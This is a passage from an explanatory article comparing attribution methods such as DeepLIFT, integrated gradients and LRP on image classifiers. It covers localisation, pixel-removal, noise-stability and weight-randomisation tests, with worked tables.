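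The pointing game gives a different order. DeepLIFT was the best of these three on ResNet-50 and the worst on VGG-16. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients still switched places between the two networks when the researchers averaged the heatmaps over 16-by-16-pixel squares, so the reversal isn't due to a few stray pixels.

LRP with the ε-rule beat DeepLIFT on all four measures on both networks. With a negligible ε, this rule would give the same scores as gradient × input on these ReLU networks. The researchers set ε to 0.5, which reduces the credit passed through units whose sums are close to zero. They chose this value by testing seven on a separate set of 50 photographs. They ran only one version of DeepLIFT, which had no settings to adjust. A variant of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions did better still on ResNet-50, with 0.711 of its score inside the object and a logit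 of 4.53 after removal.

The gap between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients is compatible with the Sensitivity-n results. Ancona and colleagues removed random sets of pixels, whereas this test removed each method's top-ranked pixels. Two methods can predict the effects of removing random sets about equally well and still disagree about which pixels rank highest.

### What the photograph measures can show

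The localisation measures (the score inside the object and the pointing game) show whether a heatmap matches a person's outline of the object, not whether it matches the network's reasoning. If a classifier recognises a boat partly by the water around it, an accurate explanation gives some credit to the water and so scores lower. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that agreement with outlines is not faithfulness to the network, and its own best-localising methods did worse in the removal test than the best versions of LRP.

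The pointing game can also favour coarse heatmaps. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for whole image patches, scored 0.954 on VGG-16 when the test counted a success if any pixel of its top-scoring patch was inside the object. When the researchers instead picked one pixel at random from that patch, the score fell to 0.826. DeepLIFT's score stayed at 0.701 because its highest attribution usually belonged to a single pixel.

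The removal test is closer to what DeepLIFT claims to measure, but it discards the signs of the scores. It removes pixels in order of the absolute value of their scores, so a pixel that strongly lowers the output goes early, and removing it raises the logit. A small example shows the effect. For $y = 3x_1 - 4x_2 + x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, the exact scores are 3, −4 and 1:

| Order of removal | Output after each removal | Average |
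|---|---|---|
| By absolute score: $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_3$ | 4, 1, 0 | 1.67 |
| By signed score: $x_1$, $x_3$, $x_2$ | −3, −4, 0 | −2.33 |

The scores are perfect in both rows, but the first order looks much worse. This matters for methods with signed scores, such as DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the ε-rule. Coarse methods that mark only the evidence for a class don't have this problem. The comparison between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients is less affected, since both produce signed scores.

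All the methods in the table did poorly on the noise test. They scored above 1, which means that the heatmap changed by more than its own size. On ResNet-50, even DeepLIFT's average change over the noisy copies was 1.00. This agrees with the earlier finding by Ghorbani and colleagues that small random changes to an image reorder the top-scoring pixels. Grad-CAM, which calculates a coarse heatmap at the last convolutional layer and enlarges it, changed far less. Its largest change averaged 0.292 across the photographs. But a heatmap that did not depend on the photograph would score 0, so stability alone is not evidence of accuracy.

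### Randomising the whole network

*Playing the Network Backward* also repeats a test that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. The researchers replaced the weights of every convolutional and dense layer with random ones, then compared each method's heatmaps before and after using the rank correlation of the absolute scores. A value near 0 means the original pixel ranking has disappeared.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
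|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0.216 | 0.224 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0.341 | 0.250 |

Any similarity that remains after randomisation must come from something other than the learned weights in the randomised layers. For DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, the image is a likely source, because both methods multiply by the input's difference from the reference. Pixels that differ strongly from the reference therefore tend to get large scores whatever the weights are. The gradient in this test was not multiplied by the input. On ResNet-50, the normalisation layers also kept their trained values, which may explain why even the gradient stayed at 0.148.

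KernelSHAP and LIME score patches taken from the photograph itself, so the image still affects the edges in their heatmaps after randomisation. On VGG-16, the correlation between the edges before and after randomisation was about 0.86 for these two methods, compared with 0.34 for DeepLIFT.

These results don't contradict Sixt and colleagues, who found that information from the later layers does reach DeepLIFT's heatmap. The newer test shows that part of the heatmap looks the same even when none of that information is meaningful. A user who sees the outline of a dog in a DeepLIFT heatmap can't conclude from that alone that the network has learned to recognise dogs.

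### What the comparisons leave out

*Playing the Network Backward* ran DeepLIFT only on the two convolutional networks. Its main comparison is on ViT-B/16, a transformer for images, where the logit after removal was 7.93 for integrated gradients and 6.43 for LRP rules designed for transformers. DeepLIFT's good results against integrated gradients therefore may not hold for transformers, whose products and softmaxes need their own rules.

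The ranking of the methods can also depend on the reference, as it did in the intrusion-detection study by El-Mahmoud and colleagues. A benchmark that uses only one reference for each method can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the reference.

Most of these tests leave out RevealCancel. Ancona and colleagues didn't include it, and the photograph benchmark and Ghorbani and colleagues' stability test used only Rescale. Dejl and colleagues applied RevealCancel to a single patient's prediction but not in their measured comparisons. This is probably partly because Captum, the usual choice for PyTorch models, doesn't offer the rule. The main measurements in its favour still come from Shrikumar and her co-authors.

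Adding RevealCancel to the existing benchmarks wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. In the three-input example above, the correlation can't distinguish the two rules. Rescale predicts the effect of removing single inputs exactly, while RevealCancel has an average error of a third. For pairs, both have an average error of a third. Yet RevealCancel's scores are closer to the Shapley values, 0.83, 0.83 and −0.67. Removing one input from the full set measures its effect when it is added last, whereas the Shapley value averages its effect over all the orders in which inputs can be added. A removal test can therefore favour Rescale even where RevealCancel works as its designers intended.
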